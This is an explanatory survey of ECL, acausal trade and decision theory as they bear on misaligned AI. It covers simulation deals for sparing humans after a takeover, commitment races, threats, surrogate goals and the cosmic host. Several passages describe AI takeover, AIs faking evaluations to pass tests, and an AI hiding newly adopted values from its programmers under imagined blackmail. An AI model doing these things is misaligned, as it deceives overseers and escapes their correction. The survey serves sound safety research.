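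A successful civilization simulates AIs that have just taken over, along with the humans in their power. If a simulated AI spares its humans, the civilization makes some real paperclips. An AI that has really taken over can't tell whether it is one of the simulated ones, so it has to consider that sparing humans may earn it paperclips.

The price turns out to be simple to calculate. Suppose that for every civilization that keeps control, *F* others lose it, and that each real AI would give up one star system by sparing humans. The successful civilization runs *N* simulations and pays *R* star systems' worth of paperclips for each simulated AI that spares its humans. If the AI considers itself equally likely to be any of these *N* + *F* AIs, it expects to gain *NR*/(*N* + *F*) from sparing humans and to lose *F*/(*N* + *F*). It should therefore spare them if

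*NR* > *F*.

*NR* is also the total the successful civilization gives up. If it runs more simulations, it can give up less for each one, but the total always has to be slightly more than one star system per civilization saved. If one civilization in a million keeps control, and each successful one has 10²⁰ star systems, it has to give up about a million of them, or one in 10¹⁴.

An updateless AI reaches the same conclusion without considering whether it is simulated, because a policy of sparing humans gives up *F* star systems and gains *NR* for its values. Even a CDT agent would spare humans on these terms if it cared about paperclips outside the simulation, because in a simulation its choice would cause the reward.

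Nate Soares rejects this sort of hope. He opens *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022) with what he considers a common confusion, that agents following FDT and related theories are friendly to one another. His example is a tweet by Will Eden suggesting that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. Matolcsi wrote his post partly in reply to Soares's claims that decision theory won't save humanity and that clever simulation arguments can't trick a superintelligence into submission.

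Soares is right that FDT doesn't make an agent generous. A paperclip maximizer that follows FDT spares humans only if this gets it more paperclips, and in the calculation above the successful humans have to give up at least one star system for each one it leaves alone. But this also means the scheme doesn't depend on tricking the AI. An AI that understands the scheme perfectly still gains from accepting, provided that those humans really do give up the star systems.

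However, the AI might be able to tell that it isn't in a simulation. If its observations make simulation a thousand times less likely than it would be based on the numbers alone, the successful civilization has to offer a thousand times as much, or a billion star systems. This is still only one in 10¹¹ of what it has. But if the AI can rule out simulation altogether, no offer is enough. The scheme also fails if fewer than one civilization in 10²⁰ keeps control, because the successful civilization would then have to offer more than it has.

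It isn't obvious that successful humans would keep their side of the deal. People who didn't yet know whether they would keep control of their AI might gladly promise a tiny share of their resources if they won in exchange for survival if they lost. Once they had won, they would be in the same position as someone asked for $100 after the coin has landed tails. A causal decision theorist would think it was too late to help the losers. Even an updateless civilization might prefer to spend its million star systems on creating a million new happy societies nearby, which is Finnveden's condition again. The people most likely to keep the deal are those who think saving existing people is more important than creating new ones.

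Others besides successful humans could also run simulations, and they could reward AIs for using the solar system in some other way. The AI would have to weigh all of these possible rewards. Oesterheld's *Values and non-causal reasoning of superintelligent AIs* mentions a related danger. Some value systems imply a willingness to manipulate what other AIs believe about the environment they are probably in, and these "mean" values may control more resources than one would otherwise expect.

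### How it would treat everyone else

A misaligned AI might also spread through space and meet other civilizations, or make decisions that matter to ones it could never meet. People on Earth may care how the AI treats these civilizations because some of them share human values. ECL adds a second reason to care, which Finnveden guessed would make work on improving this treatment 1.5 to 10 times as important. According to *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, the main practical implication of ECL is to build AI that cooperates with other value systems, whether or not the AI is aligned. One advantage is that developers don't need to know exactly who else takes part in ECL or what they want.

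Developers who can't make an AI obey them might still be able to affect its other traits. In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Chi Nguyen (2024) describes this approach as trying lots of "dumb interventions" on AI systems, of which obedience is only one, and hoping that one works. Her list includes the AI's decision theory and its anthropic beliefs (what it infers from the fact that it exists in a particular place). Developers could also try to influence its attitude to acausal cooperation directly. Nguyen tends to think a more cooperative attitude would be beneficial whether or not humans stay in control.

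She also lists fussiness, roughly how hard an agent's preferences are to satisfy. She gives several possible definitions, and the same AI can be fussy under one but not another. An AI that cares only about itself is easygoing in one sense, because distant strangers can do little to frustrate its preferences. But they can also do little to satisfy them, so they have little to offer it in trade. AIs that are averse to risk, or that already have something to lose, may also be less fussy. An AI that could keep what it has by cooperating has more reason to avoid a fight than one that expects to get nothing without fighting.

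Finnveden's list overlaps with hers. It includes the absence of spite and porous values, both discussed above, and a preference for EDT over CDT. He suggests these traits could also be useful on Earth. If misaligned AIs escaped human control while humans still had a chance of winning, both sides could do better by making a deal than by going to war. Several groups of misaligned AIs might also have to deal with one another.

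Whether any of this is worth securing in advance depends partly on how easily developers can influence these traits. Finnveden thinks corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, may be unnatural and hard to train, but an absence of spite could still be easier to get. He proposes studying which traits vary with training data, prompts and training methods. Fine-tuning an AI for the desired behavior might produce only a shallow change that disappears in the strange situations that matter, such as after the AI has taken over the world, which are hard to reproduce in training. A more desperate option is to train several models in different ways and deploy the one with the best traits. Finnveden considers this very likely to fail, for example because the models might guess what the evaluators were looking for and fake it.

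People can influence an uncontrolled AI only before it takes control. Soon afterwards, the AI might also ruin its chances of cooperating by learning too much, because some deals work only if the parties commit before they know who will need help. Nguyen thinks it would be very difficult in acausal cooperation to find out first and hide this from one's partner, as someone might in ordinary life.

She is less confident about the rest. Nobody knows which decision theory is correct, if any is, or all the consequences of giving one to an AI. So she would rather make AIs better at reasoning about these topics than push them toward particular views, but she is unsure whether making AIs wiser would be good or bad if humans lost control of them. She tentatively thinks that influencing uncontrolled AIs matters less than influencing what happens if humans stay in control, though she says her view has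 often changed.

### Whether humans and AIs decide alike

People may also have a reason to benefit misaligned AIs in distant places if human decisions are evidence about what those AIs do.

This correlation is probably weaker than the one between humans and evolved aliens. Evolution shaped both humans and aliens, but AIs are designed, so their minds may differ more from ours. Humans and misaligned AIs may also face very different decisions. A person today might have to choose between two research projects, while a misaligned AI might have to choose what to do with a galaxy. And a misaligned AI has different values from humans almost by definition. If DiGiovanni is right that agents mostly correlate with those who share their values, the correlation should be especially weak.

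A superintelligent AI may also already know in detail how humans behave, in which case its own choice gives it no new evidence about them. Oesterheld replies that an AI should commit to cooperating before it finds out. He expects an AI to learn about superrationality before it knows enough about evolutionary psychology to work out what fraction of humans across the multiverse cooperate. Committing at that point would be evidence that others commit too. Overall, he concludes that humans should try to cooperate with AIs.

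The way developers now build AI complicates this reply. A language model learns about superrationality and human behavior from the same text, so there may be no clear moment when it knows about one and not the other. It would still be far from knowing what humans do across the multiverse. Learning from human text might also give a model habits of thought closer to ours than Oesterheld's contrast between evolved and designed minds suggests. But the AIs in question would have learned from other civilizations' texts, if they learned from text at all.

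Finnveden suggests one way a person's choices could correlate more strongly with those of AIs than with those of evolved beings. Someone who follows EDT might believe that many AIs also follow it but hardly any evolved beings do. Her choice would then be better evidence about the average AI than about the average evolved being. However, those AIs would doubt that they had much influence over evolved beings. Finnveden currently finds the case for cooperating with misaligned AIs weaker than the case for cooperating with evolved beings, though he thinks he might eventually conclude that the two are equally strong.

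It's also hard to say what these AIs would want. According to Oesterheld, their values depend on what their makers wanted and what their makers knew how to build. Some AIs might have a simple approximation of their makers' values, or instructions for learning those values. Others might care only about their own reward signals, so strangers would have nothing to offer them.

### A deal between very different parties

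Even if humans and AIs reason alike, they can't do the same things for each other, so it isn't clear which action by an AI would correspond to a particular human sacrifice. In *Asymmetric ECL*, Finnveden suggests considering the choice of a procedure instead. In this procedure, each agent looks for a joint policy that assigns an action to everyone. Every participant must expect to do better by following the procedure than by simply pursuing its own values, given how much it thinks its choice influences the others. The policy should also be fair and easy for others to find. The argument for following the procedure doesn't refer to anyone's particular situation, so one agent's decision to follow it may be evidence about what very different agents will do.

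For example, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any amount. Each thinks that following the procedure makes the other 50 percentage points more likely to follow it too. If the procedure has Bob send $2.33, each gains about 17 cents on average. Other amounts would also benefit both, but this one gives them equal gains.

The next case involves paperclip maximizers (clippers) and staple maximizers (staplers). Where the clippers live, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple $1, so a clipper can make six staples for every paperclip it gives up. Where the staplers live, both cost $6, so a stapler gives up one staple for every paperclip it makes. Suppose first that there is only one of each, and that following the procedure makes the other 10 points more likely to follow it. If one side can adjust how much it gives, a deal that benefits both exists only if

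*L*₁ × *L*₂ × *c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁ > 1.

*L*₁ is what the first agent can produce for the second per unit it gives up, and *L*₂ is the same quantity for the second agent producing for the first. *c*₁₂ is the first agent's influence over the second, and *c*₂₁ is the second's over the first. Here the product is 6 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06, so there is no deal.

Now suppose there are vast numbers of both. What a single agent gives up hardly matters any more, but its choice is also evidence that others of its own kind make the same sacrifice. If each agent's influence over its own kind is 20 points, the condition becomes

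*L*₁ × *L*₂ × (*c*₁₂ × *c*₂₁) / (*c*₁₁ × *c*₂₂) > 1,

where *c*₁₁ and *c*₂₂ are the two groups' influence over their own members. The result is 6 × 0.01/0.04 = 1.5, so a deal is possible. If the groups are the same size, each stapler has to make between two and three paperclips for every paperclip a clipper gives up. With fewer than two, the clippers lose, and with more than three, the staplers do. If there were ten times as many staplers, the range would be 0.2 to 0.3. The sizes of the groups therefore affect the terms but not whether a deal exists.

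Under the formula, the weaker correlation between humans and misaligned AIs makes a deal much harder to reach. Suppose each side has a tenth as much influence over the other as over its own kind. The fraction is then 1/100, and a deal requires *L*₁ × *L*₂ to exceed 100, as it would if each side produced more than ten times as much for the other as it gave up. If the influence is a third as strong instead of a tenth, the product only has to exceed 9. As with Finnveden's multiplier, only relative influence matters.

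The formula also assumes that all members of a group are in the same situation and that everyone knows the relevant numbers, including the size of each group. Finnveden points out that agents may disagree even about the group sizes, because each might take its own existence as evidence that its kind is common. Humans would also be using a very rough version of the procedure, and it's unclear whether their choices would be evidence about those of an AI that used a far more sophisticated version.

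He gives an example in which the procedure clearly goes wrong. Two players can each press a button that costs them $1, takes $1 from a third player and gives $3 to the other one of the pair. If both press, they gain $2 each and the third player loses $2. The third player has a button that costs him $1 and gives the others $1 each. If all three press, the first two gain $3 each and he loses $3. They can't compensate him fully and still keep the $2 each they would gain without him, so they have no reason to include him on fair terms. Humans could be in the third player's position if distant AIs had more to gain from cooperating with one another.

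### What it would mean to benefit distant AIs

People can't do much directly for a distant paperclip maximizer, but they could try to influence what their own AI would want if it turned out misaligned. If that AI took over, it would serve values that distant AIs share, or serve them more competently. In return, distant AIs might do something for human values. Only the values of distant AIs that care about the whole universe and are open to ECL would be worth serving, since the other AIs would give nothing back.

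Finnveden finds it very difficult to tell which changes of this kind would be good. Nobody knows what distant AIs want, so a change meant to help them might help no one. It might also remove something evolved aliens would have liked, and the case for cooperating with evolved aliens is stronger. An AI that was better at pursuing distant AIs' goals might also be better at taking over.

Even a small increase in the chance of a misaligned takeover could outweigh the benefit of making a takeover less bad. Suppose someone values human control at 1 and a misaligned takeover at 0.05 once she takes ECL into account, and puts the chance of a takeover at 20%. A change that raises the value of a takeover to 0.06 gains her 0.002 on average. If the change also raises the chance of a takeover by more than about 0.21 percentage points, she loses more than she gains. No current method could measure such a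 small increase.

Paul Christiano's essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* addresses a similar question without depending on estimates of what distant AIs want. According to Finnveden's summary, Christiano suggests simulating AIs in a position like ours, deciding whether to give power to an alien intelligence they have designed. If the simulated AIs hand power to an intelligence that itself behaved cooperatively, humans may have reason to hand power to those AIs. The moral argument for this is the Golden Rule, and the decision-theoretic argument is that humans might be in such a simulation themselves and could gain power by behaving cooperatively.

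People could learn something about one particular AI from a test like this, while ECL gives them only a general reason to favor a whole class of AIs. But an AI that guessed what the test was for could pass it without being cooperative in the intended sense, and a CDT agent would have a good reason to do so. Finnveden calls the whole idea "incredibly complicated". *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* reports that Christiano also saw a risk that too much sympathy for AI could distract people from building AI that shares their values.

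People also disagree about how valuable a misaligned AI's future would be in itself. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, one commenter says optimists picture AIs as humanity's children, spreading through the universe and making their own strange kind of art. He finds an automated PepsiCo doing its own version of maximizing profit just as realistic. Another commenter says their greater sympathy for unaligned AIs comes from thinking about the systems people are likely to build, not from comparing AIs to children.

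### How much less alignment would matter

If we should give some weight to the values of distant misaligned AIs, then a takeover by an AI that shares those values is slightly less bad than it seemed, and preventing it is slightly less important. Finnveden considers this a minor effect that is unlikely to reduce the value of prevention work by more than half.

Suppose someone values human control at 1 and gives the values of a random ECL-sympathetic AI a weight of *w*. If a misaligned AI has probability *s* of both having universe-wide values and being open to ECL, preventing a takeover is worth 1 − *ws* instead of 1. Finnveden would be surprised if ECL justified a *w* above one half. With *w* at one half, prevention would keep half its value even if every misaligned AI met both conditions. With *w* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.25, it would lose only 5%. *w* could be zero if human decisions provide no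 evidence about what AIs do.

ECL also makes it somewhat less important to prevent human extinction from causes such as pandemics and war, the main alternative priority for people concerned about the far future. If humans died out this way, alien civilizations could eventually use some of the space humans would have settled, and ECL gives people a reason to care about those aliens. Finnveden once estimated that only about a third of the space humans could reach first would stay empty without humans. He now also gives a two-thirds chance that intelligence would evolve on Earth again, so only about a tenth of the space would be lost to everyone. In the extreme case, where ECL took someone from not caring about aliens at all to caring about them as much as humans, preventing such extinctions would become about a tenth as important. Finnveden expects a much smaller change, because he doubts that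 ECL would lead people to give random alien values more than half the weight they give their own.

ECL may even make alignment more important compared with preventing other kinds of extinction, because a misaligned AI can take space that aliens would otherwise use. In a footnote, Finnveden imagines a civilization that shifts its efforts so that the risk of an AI takeover falls by 0.1% and the risk of other kinds of extinction rises by 0.1001%. The civilization's total risk goes up, but the shift could still be worthwhile because it sometimes leaves its neighbors empty space instead of space controlled by an AI. This assumes that the aliens would do reasonably well with the space, as a reader of *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* noted about a similar argument.

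How much the chance that a misaligned AI would spare humanity affects these priorities depends on what a person values. Someone who cares mainly about the people now alive could reasonably consider a takeover much less bad if she expected the AI to leave them the solar system. That expectation would make little difference to someone who cares about what happens throughout the universe, because the AI would still take nearly all the other star systems that humans could have reached.

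## Should developers build cooperation in, leave it to the AI, or wait?

A developer who thinks advanced AI should probably cooperate with distant civilizations, but isn't sure the argument works, has roughly four options. She could write the compromise utility function into the AI as its goal. She could give the AI a decision procedure that would lead it to the compromise, if one exists. She could build an AI that does what people want and let people decide about distant civilizations later. Or she could keep early AIs from thinking about the subject until they and we understand it better. She could combine some of these, such as by keeping today's systems away from the subject while she studies decision procedures for later ones.

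### Writing the compromise into the AI

Oesterheld suggests that developers could give an AI a wider range of values, with extra weight on concerns that most civilizations are likely to share. More ambitiously, they could make its goal refer directly to the values of superrational cooperators across the multiverse. The AI would look for such agents in its model of the world, work out what they want and add it up. An AI built to serve human values would have to do much the same with humans. Oesterheld tentatively guesses that cooperators might be easier to identify than humans, because they could be described more briefly.

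An AI that wanted what distant civilizations want would serve them even if it followed causal decision theory and rejected the argument for evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). But Oesterheld thinks most people are unlikely to agree to give an AI such a goal, and he warns that it backfires if the analysis behind it is wrong. If ECL doesn't work at all, the AI spends resources on distant civilizations' goals and its makers get nothing in return.

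In the example with 100 units on each side, suppose there is a 50% chance that cooperation works, meaning that B exists and its AI does whatever A's AI does. Otherwise, helping gets A nothing. A then ends up with the following amounts:

| What A's AI does | If cooperation works | If it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always helps, because the compromise is its goal | 300 | 0 | 150 |
| Finds out whether cooperation works and is always right | 300 | 100 | 200 |
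| Finds out, but is right only 60% of the time | 220 | 60 | 140 |
| Never helps | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With these numbers, an AI that judges for itself must be right more than two thirds of the time to do better than one with the compromise built in. If cooperation has less than a one-third chance of working, a built-in compromise is worse than never helping.

### Letting the AI work it out

Oesterheld sees several advantages in giving the AI a sound decision theory and letting it find the compromise. The AI can correct human mistakes about what the compromise is. If it discovers that there are no other civilizations, it can stop making concessions to them. But developers would need to know which decision theory their architecture and training will produce, and the Kimi experiment showed that this can be hard to predict.

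Wei Dai doubts that humans can supply the right decision theory in time, because the field has many open problems and progress on them is slow. He wouldn't be comfortable with an AI using a human-specified theory to decide whether to take part in ECL, let alone how. He would rather make sure that AIs are competent at philosophy and let them solve decision theory before they make such decisions.

Chi Nguyen replied that she agreed with much of this, and that she hadn't committed fully to the subject partly because the existing ideas didn't excite her. But she didn't want people to conclude too much from that, since nobody had great ideas for aligning AI at first either.

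One difficulty with Dai's proposal is that an AI trying to solve decision theory has to start with some way of judging the arguments. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from April 2026, cites work by Cooper and colleagues for the claim that attitudes about decision theory don't correct themselves. If so, a very capable AI might refine its initial view rather than correct it.

In *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI*, Nguyen describes three levels of intervention. Developers could prepare AIs for difficult philosophical questions in general, improve their reasoning about particular topics such as decision theory, or steer them toward particular views. She thinks general preparation would achieve the most but is the hardest, while steering is the easiest and might be a last resort. Preparation could include discussing acausal cooperation during training,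 so that an AI doesn't first meet the idea when it is already making important decisions. But such discussion might make the AI harder to control. Developers could also train it to recognize questions with little data that depend heavily on intuition, and to defer to people on them.

### Leaving it to later reflection

In *Implications of ECL*, Finnveden says it is very important for humanity to understand these topics eventually, but he is inclined to leave most questions about how to act on them for later. A developer who agrees with him would concentrate on making AI do what people intend. She wouldn't need a theory of ECL, and her work wouldn't suffer if ECL turned out to be mistaken. But distant civilizations would gain nothing from her AI if the people in charge of it never considered ECL.

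Finnveden makes an exception for mistakes that nobody could undo. People might rush into unwise commitments, or they or their AIs might learn too much too early, which could destroy their influence if they follow EDT. He notes that nobody has yet formalized a decision theory whose followers can't be harmed by information.

Nguyen and Will Aldred argue in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that now may be the only time people can influence some AIs. These include AIs that turn out misaligned and aligned AIs whose owners don't want them to consider ECL. An AI might also share its makers' values but make grave errors when it starts to reason about something so unlike its training. They add that an agent's acausal influence may shrink over time, which would be a reason to commit early.

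They think working on this does more than pass the job to a later AI. A civilization's attempt to build a cooperative AI is evidence that others are trying too, and the civilization benefits from the attempts that succeed even if its own fails. But its attempt has to be genuine, because a half-hearted effort is evidence that efforts elsewhere are half-hearted too.

Nguyen and Aldred's case is strongest if people and AIs won't all eventually reach the same view of decision theory, since waiting loses little if they will. But without that agreement, an early mistake could also be permanent, so the argument more clearly supports improving how AIs reason than pushing them toward ECL. Nguyen and Aldred also concede that such work might reduce the chance of aligning AI successfully.

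### Keeping early AIs away from the subject

Finnveden mentions that it might be good to prevent early AI systems from thinking about these topics. *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, goes much further and recommends designing the first advanced AI so that it doesn't think about aliens at all. It argues that no known task requires an AI to think about distant superintelligences unless the AI is meant to act with full autonomy, and that thinking about them is dangerous in several ways. A detailed model of a hostile mind might escape from the part of the AI that runs it. The AI might give in to blackmail or come to hold false beliefs about its surroundings. It might also create and mistreat conscious beings inside its own simulations.

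Arbital acknowledges that it would be hard to keep a capable AI from thinking about aliens. The AI would naturally start to consider them if it wondered, for example, why humans have never found any. To avoid thinking about them, it would have to set aside that question, which bears on many others.

In the discussion, one commenter finds the worry about hostile simulated minds very unconvincing. The commenter argues that an AI using that much computing power would also be thinking about how to think, so the important question is whether it can judge its own robustness, a problem developers have to solve anyway. The commenter also fears that raising concerns this strange will make it harder for researchers to get their more solid ones taken seriously. The reply is that the danger comes from an AI with great power but limited aims that contains something smaller whose aims are not limited.

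Another objection is that trying to stop a sophisticated AI from imagining these scenarios seems futile if humans can imagine them. The objection is stronger now that developers train models on human text, which includes the arguments for ECL and descriptions of its dangers. Developers could filter that text or train a model to avoid the subject. But a model trained to avoid a subject may still be able to reason about it, and that reasoning would be harder for people to check.

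### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, proposes another aim, building an AI that would respect the norms of much more powerful agents elsewhere. These agents, which he calls the "cosmic host", might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent AIs, whoever is simulating our world, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, because any one of several theories would imply it.

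Other civilizations can influence what happens here even if they can't reach us. They can model how agents here behave and act partly on the results in places those agents care about. If they also model one another, they may settle on common norms.

Bostrom thinks humans would have prudential and moral reasons to respect such norms. He compares this to sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who have all asked to keep the window open. A passenger who wants it closed may have a moral reason to leave it open even if she is strong enough to get her way. He thinks humans should likewise make any superintelligence they build a "good cosmic citizen". Its own goals might still count for something, but the norms would determine how much. The norms might give one vote to each civilization or to each joule of energy, and Bostrom says we shouldn't simply insist on whichever scheme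 we like best.

He suggests that the host would care more about how cooperative an AI is than about exactly what it wants. How cooperative an AI is depends partly on its decision theory and partly on whether a modest amount of resources can satisfy it. He says humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. It might be easier to give an AI goals that modest resources can satisfy than to align it fully with human wishes.

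Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that make it much more likely that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He worries less about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety mechanisms, because competitors will soon catch up, than about a global moratorium, which might become permanent. He finds it very unclear whether faster development would produce AIs that the host liked better. The host might even prefer a misaligned AI if its own members were mostly misaligned AIs and they all wanted the same thing.

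*What can we say about the cosmic host*, written in early 2026, describes the argument as a ladder of assumptions. Advanced civilizations have to be rational in some useful sense, coordinate on a large scale and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Some of those preferences have to give us reasons to act, and an AI has to be able to discover them. Each assumption can fail. Some civilizations might hide, lie dormant for billions of years or not care what happens elsewhere. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can enforce it is domination rather than a norm, which weakens the moral reason to comply. Very different civilizations may also use different decision theories, so their decisions might not correlate enough for them to coordinate without contact.

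The same essay calls Bostrom's humility sensible but of little practical use, because nobody can follow norms without knowing what they are. It also reports early tests of whether a constitution, a written set of principles, could steer selected language models on these questions. Each family of models had its own tendencies, and all kept a human point of view that the constitution didn't easily change.

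These objections weaken the case for obeying the host more than they weaken Bostrom's practical advice. A cooperative AI that needs few resources could be useful even if there is no host, because humans and other AIs on Earth would find it easier to deal with.

### Commitment races

An AI that deals with other powerful agents may want to commit itself before they do. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes agents who choose only by expected consequences as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten others whenever that seems likely to work and give in whenever resisting would leave them worse off.

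The standard example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | Bob swerves | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Alice drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If Bob sees Alice throw her steering wheel out of the window, he swerves, because he loses 1 by swerving and 10 by driving on. But suppose each must decide whether to throw out the wheel before seeing what the other does. Let *x* be the chance that Bob throws his out, and assume that both swerve if both keep their wheels. Alice then expects 1 − 11*x* from throwing hers out and −*x* from keeping it, so she should throw it out if *x* is below 10%. If each driver thinks the other's chance of doing so is below 10%, both throw out their wheels and lose 10.

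Alice and Bob would be more careful if their decisions were correlated. Suppose Alice is certain that Bob will keep his steering wheel if she keeps hers, but thinks he might throw his out if she throws hers out. She should keep hers if she thinks the chance of him doing so is more than one in eleven. This may be why a participant in the discussion of *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* suggested that commitment races don't seem to make much sense for ECL on its own. The danger is greater for agents who model each other's decisions but don't think alike.

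Between distant agents, committing "first" means committing before learning what the other has committed to, regardless of the date. No real agent that becomes updateless can think through beforehand everything it is committing itself to. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

He imagines two AIs that each commit early to punishing bullies. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each counts the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. If one of them had human values, its makers would consider the outcome worse than if they had built a paperclip maximizer.

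A more intelligent AI might foresee this, but Kokotajlo thinks there is pressure to commit before the AI becomes that intelligent. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post, argued that a superintelligence could resist influence by not simulating the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The author now hopes only that the proposal might prevent disaster when commitments are slightly incompatible.

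Building in the compromise commits the AI early to particular weights, and other agents may have chosen different ones. An AI that adopts an updateless decision procedure before thinking carefully runs a similar risk. Leaving the decision to later reflection avoids this risk as long as nobody makes commitments in the meantime. An AI that never thinks about distant agents can't race them to commit first, and they have little reason to make commitments aimed at an AI that won't notice them.

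CLR favors a remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Suppose two AIs each lock in a demand for 60 of 100 units before seeing the other's demand, and fighting would leave each with 10. They could have added a clause beforehand under which, if their demands clashed, each would propose alternatives that are better for both, and they would accept one if their proposals matched. CLR cites a version that leaves neither side worse off than if it had accepted the other's demand, so each AI would get at least 40.

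The AIs don't have to agree on what is fair, and neither has to lower its demand. However, each might demand more if it knows that a clash will be less harmful. Each may therefore refuse to take part unless it is confident that the clause won't raise the other's demand.

One commenter on the agenda asks why powerful AIs wouldn't figure this out by themselves. CLR expects they probably would, but worries that someone might rule it out by mistake first. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve, the AI could never adopt some of the proposed remedies.

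### Threats from distant agents

In Arbital's example of blackmail, an AI imagines a distant paperclip maximizer and concludes that the maximizer will do something terrible unless the AI starts to value paperclips and hides this from its programmers. The AI might then comply, even though nobody has sent it a message.

Only some AIs are vulnerable to this. An AI that never models the maximizer can't respond to the threat, and an AI that doesn't care about distant places has no reason to. A CDT agent would also ignore it unless it suspected it was in a simulation. So the traits that would let an AI take part in acausal cooperation also expose it to threats. Giving an AI a non-causal decision theory without preparing it for threats could be worse than leaving it with CDT.

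One proposed defense is for the AI never to give in to threats, so that a rational agent has no reason to make them. A commenter on CLR's agenda expects smart agents with FDT or a similar theory to solve the problem roughly this way. One objection is that the other agent may have committed itself to a threat earlier, when it expected a different policy, and may no longer be able to back down when it meets an AI that won't give in.

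Another defense is a surrogate goal, which Oesterheld proposed in unpublished work in 2016, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Suppose B's AI might threaten to torture simulated people unless A's AI hands over 20 units. A's AI decides in advance to treat deleting a worthless file as equally bad, and to give in to threats against the file just as often. If deleting the file takes fewer resources than simulating torture, B's AI will threaten the file instead. B's AI still gets its 20 units as often as before, but when A's AI refuses, B's AI deletes a file and nobody suffers.

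CLR thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If so, a developer who waits too long could lose this defense. Adopting surrogate goals wouldn't require the AI to take part in ECL, though.

### Simulated surroundings

A distant superintelligence could also try to change what an AI believes about its own situation. *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, a 2016 Arbital page edited by Yudkowsky and others, describes how it could do this by running simulations that our AI can't tell apart from reality, as in Matolcsi's proposal for saving humans. If it runs a million of them, our AI may conclude that it is almost certainly in one.

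Unlike the successful humans in that proposal, the simulator doesn't need to offer the AI anything. Suppose the AI's goal is to do what its programmers really want, and it identifies the programmers as whoever is causing the keystrokes it receives. If it decides that the keystrokes most likely come from a simulator, it will start to serve the simulator.

For this to work, the AI has to reason about what causes its observations. It has to expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to reason about their own choices much as an FDT agent would. Its goals also have to depend on beliefs that those superintelligences can change. An AI that serves its makers' intentions could easily meet the last condition. So could an AI whose goal refers to the values of distant cooperators, since it knows about them only through its own model of the world.

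Arbital again recommends that the AI not think about distant superintelligences. Developers could also make the AI's goals depend partly on direct signals they control, and install alarms that go off if it starts to imagine how such a superintelligence might manipulate it.

One commenter is more optimistic, arguing that people can correct the AI if it makes only a few mistakes because it thinks it is in a simulation, provided that a few mistakes can't do serious damage. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes, but the commenter would call this a failure to learn, because a hundred wrong predictions should convince it that it isn't in one. The reply is that the belief may be true. A superintelligence would need very few resources to simulate an early AI, so it might really run the million simulations, and then a safeguard that removes only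 false beliefs wouldn't help.

### Who is working on this

Very few people are working on these questions. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is not currently a research priority even at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center's annual review (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2025) listed work on "acausal safety", including summaries of an internal "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade. The Center was trying to raise $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, which also covers other research.

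According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, its two research areas are now safe Pareto improvements and the personalities that language models acquire in training. CLR describes its capacity for work on safe Pareto improvements as very limited, and only one of its eight summer fellows was working on them. DiGiovanni, who leads that work, doubts that ECL should guide anyone's actions. DiGiovanni's *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (2026) sets out how to test whether current models reason in ways that would rule out safe Pareto improvements.

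CLR also plans to approach AI companies. For now, it wants them to keep safe Pareto improvements possible, perhaps by including good material about them in training data, rather than make expensive changes. Some developers already measure related attitudes. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 includes DTBench results.

In March 2024, Nguyen wrote that some people who had thought hard about acausal cooperation believed that making future AIs take part in ECL would be very beneficial and reasonably feasible. No single report had examined the case for this in depth. She had started one but set it aside, at least temporarily.
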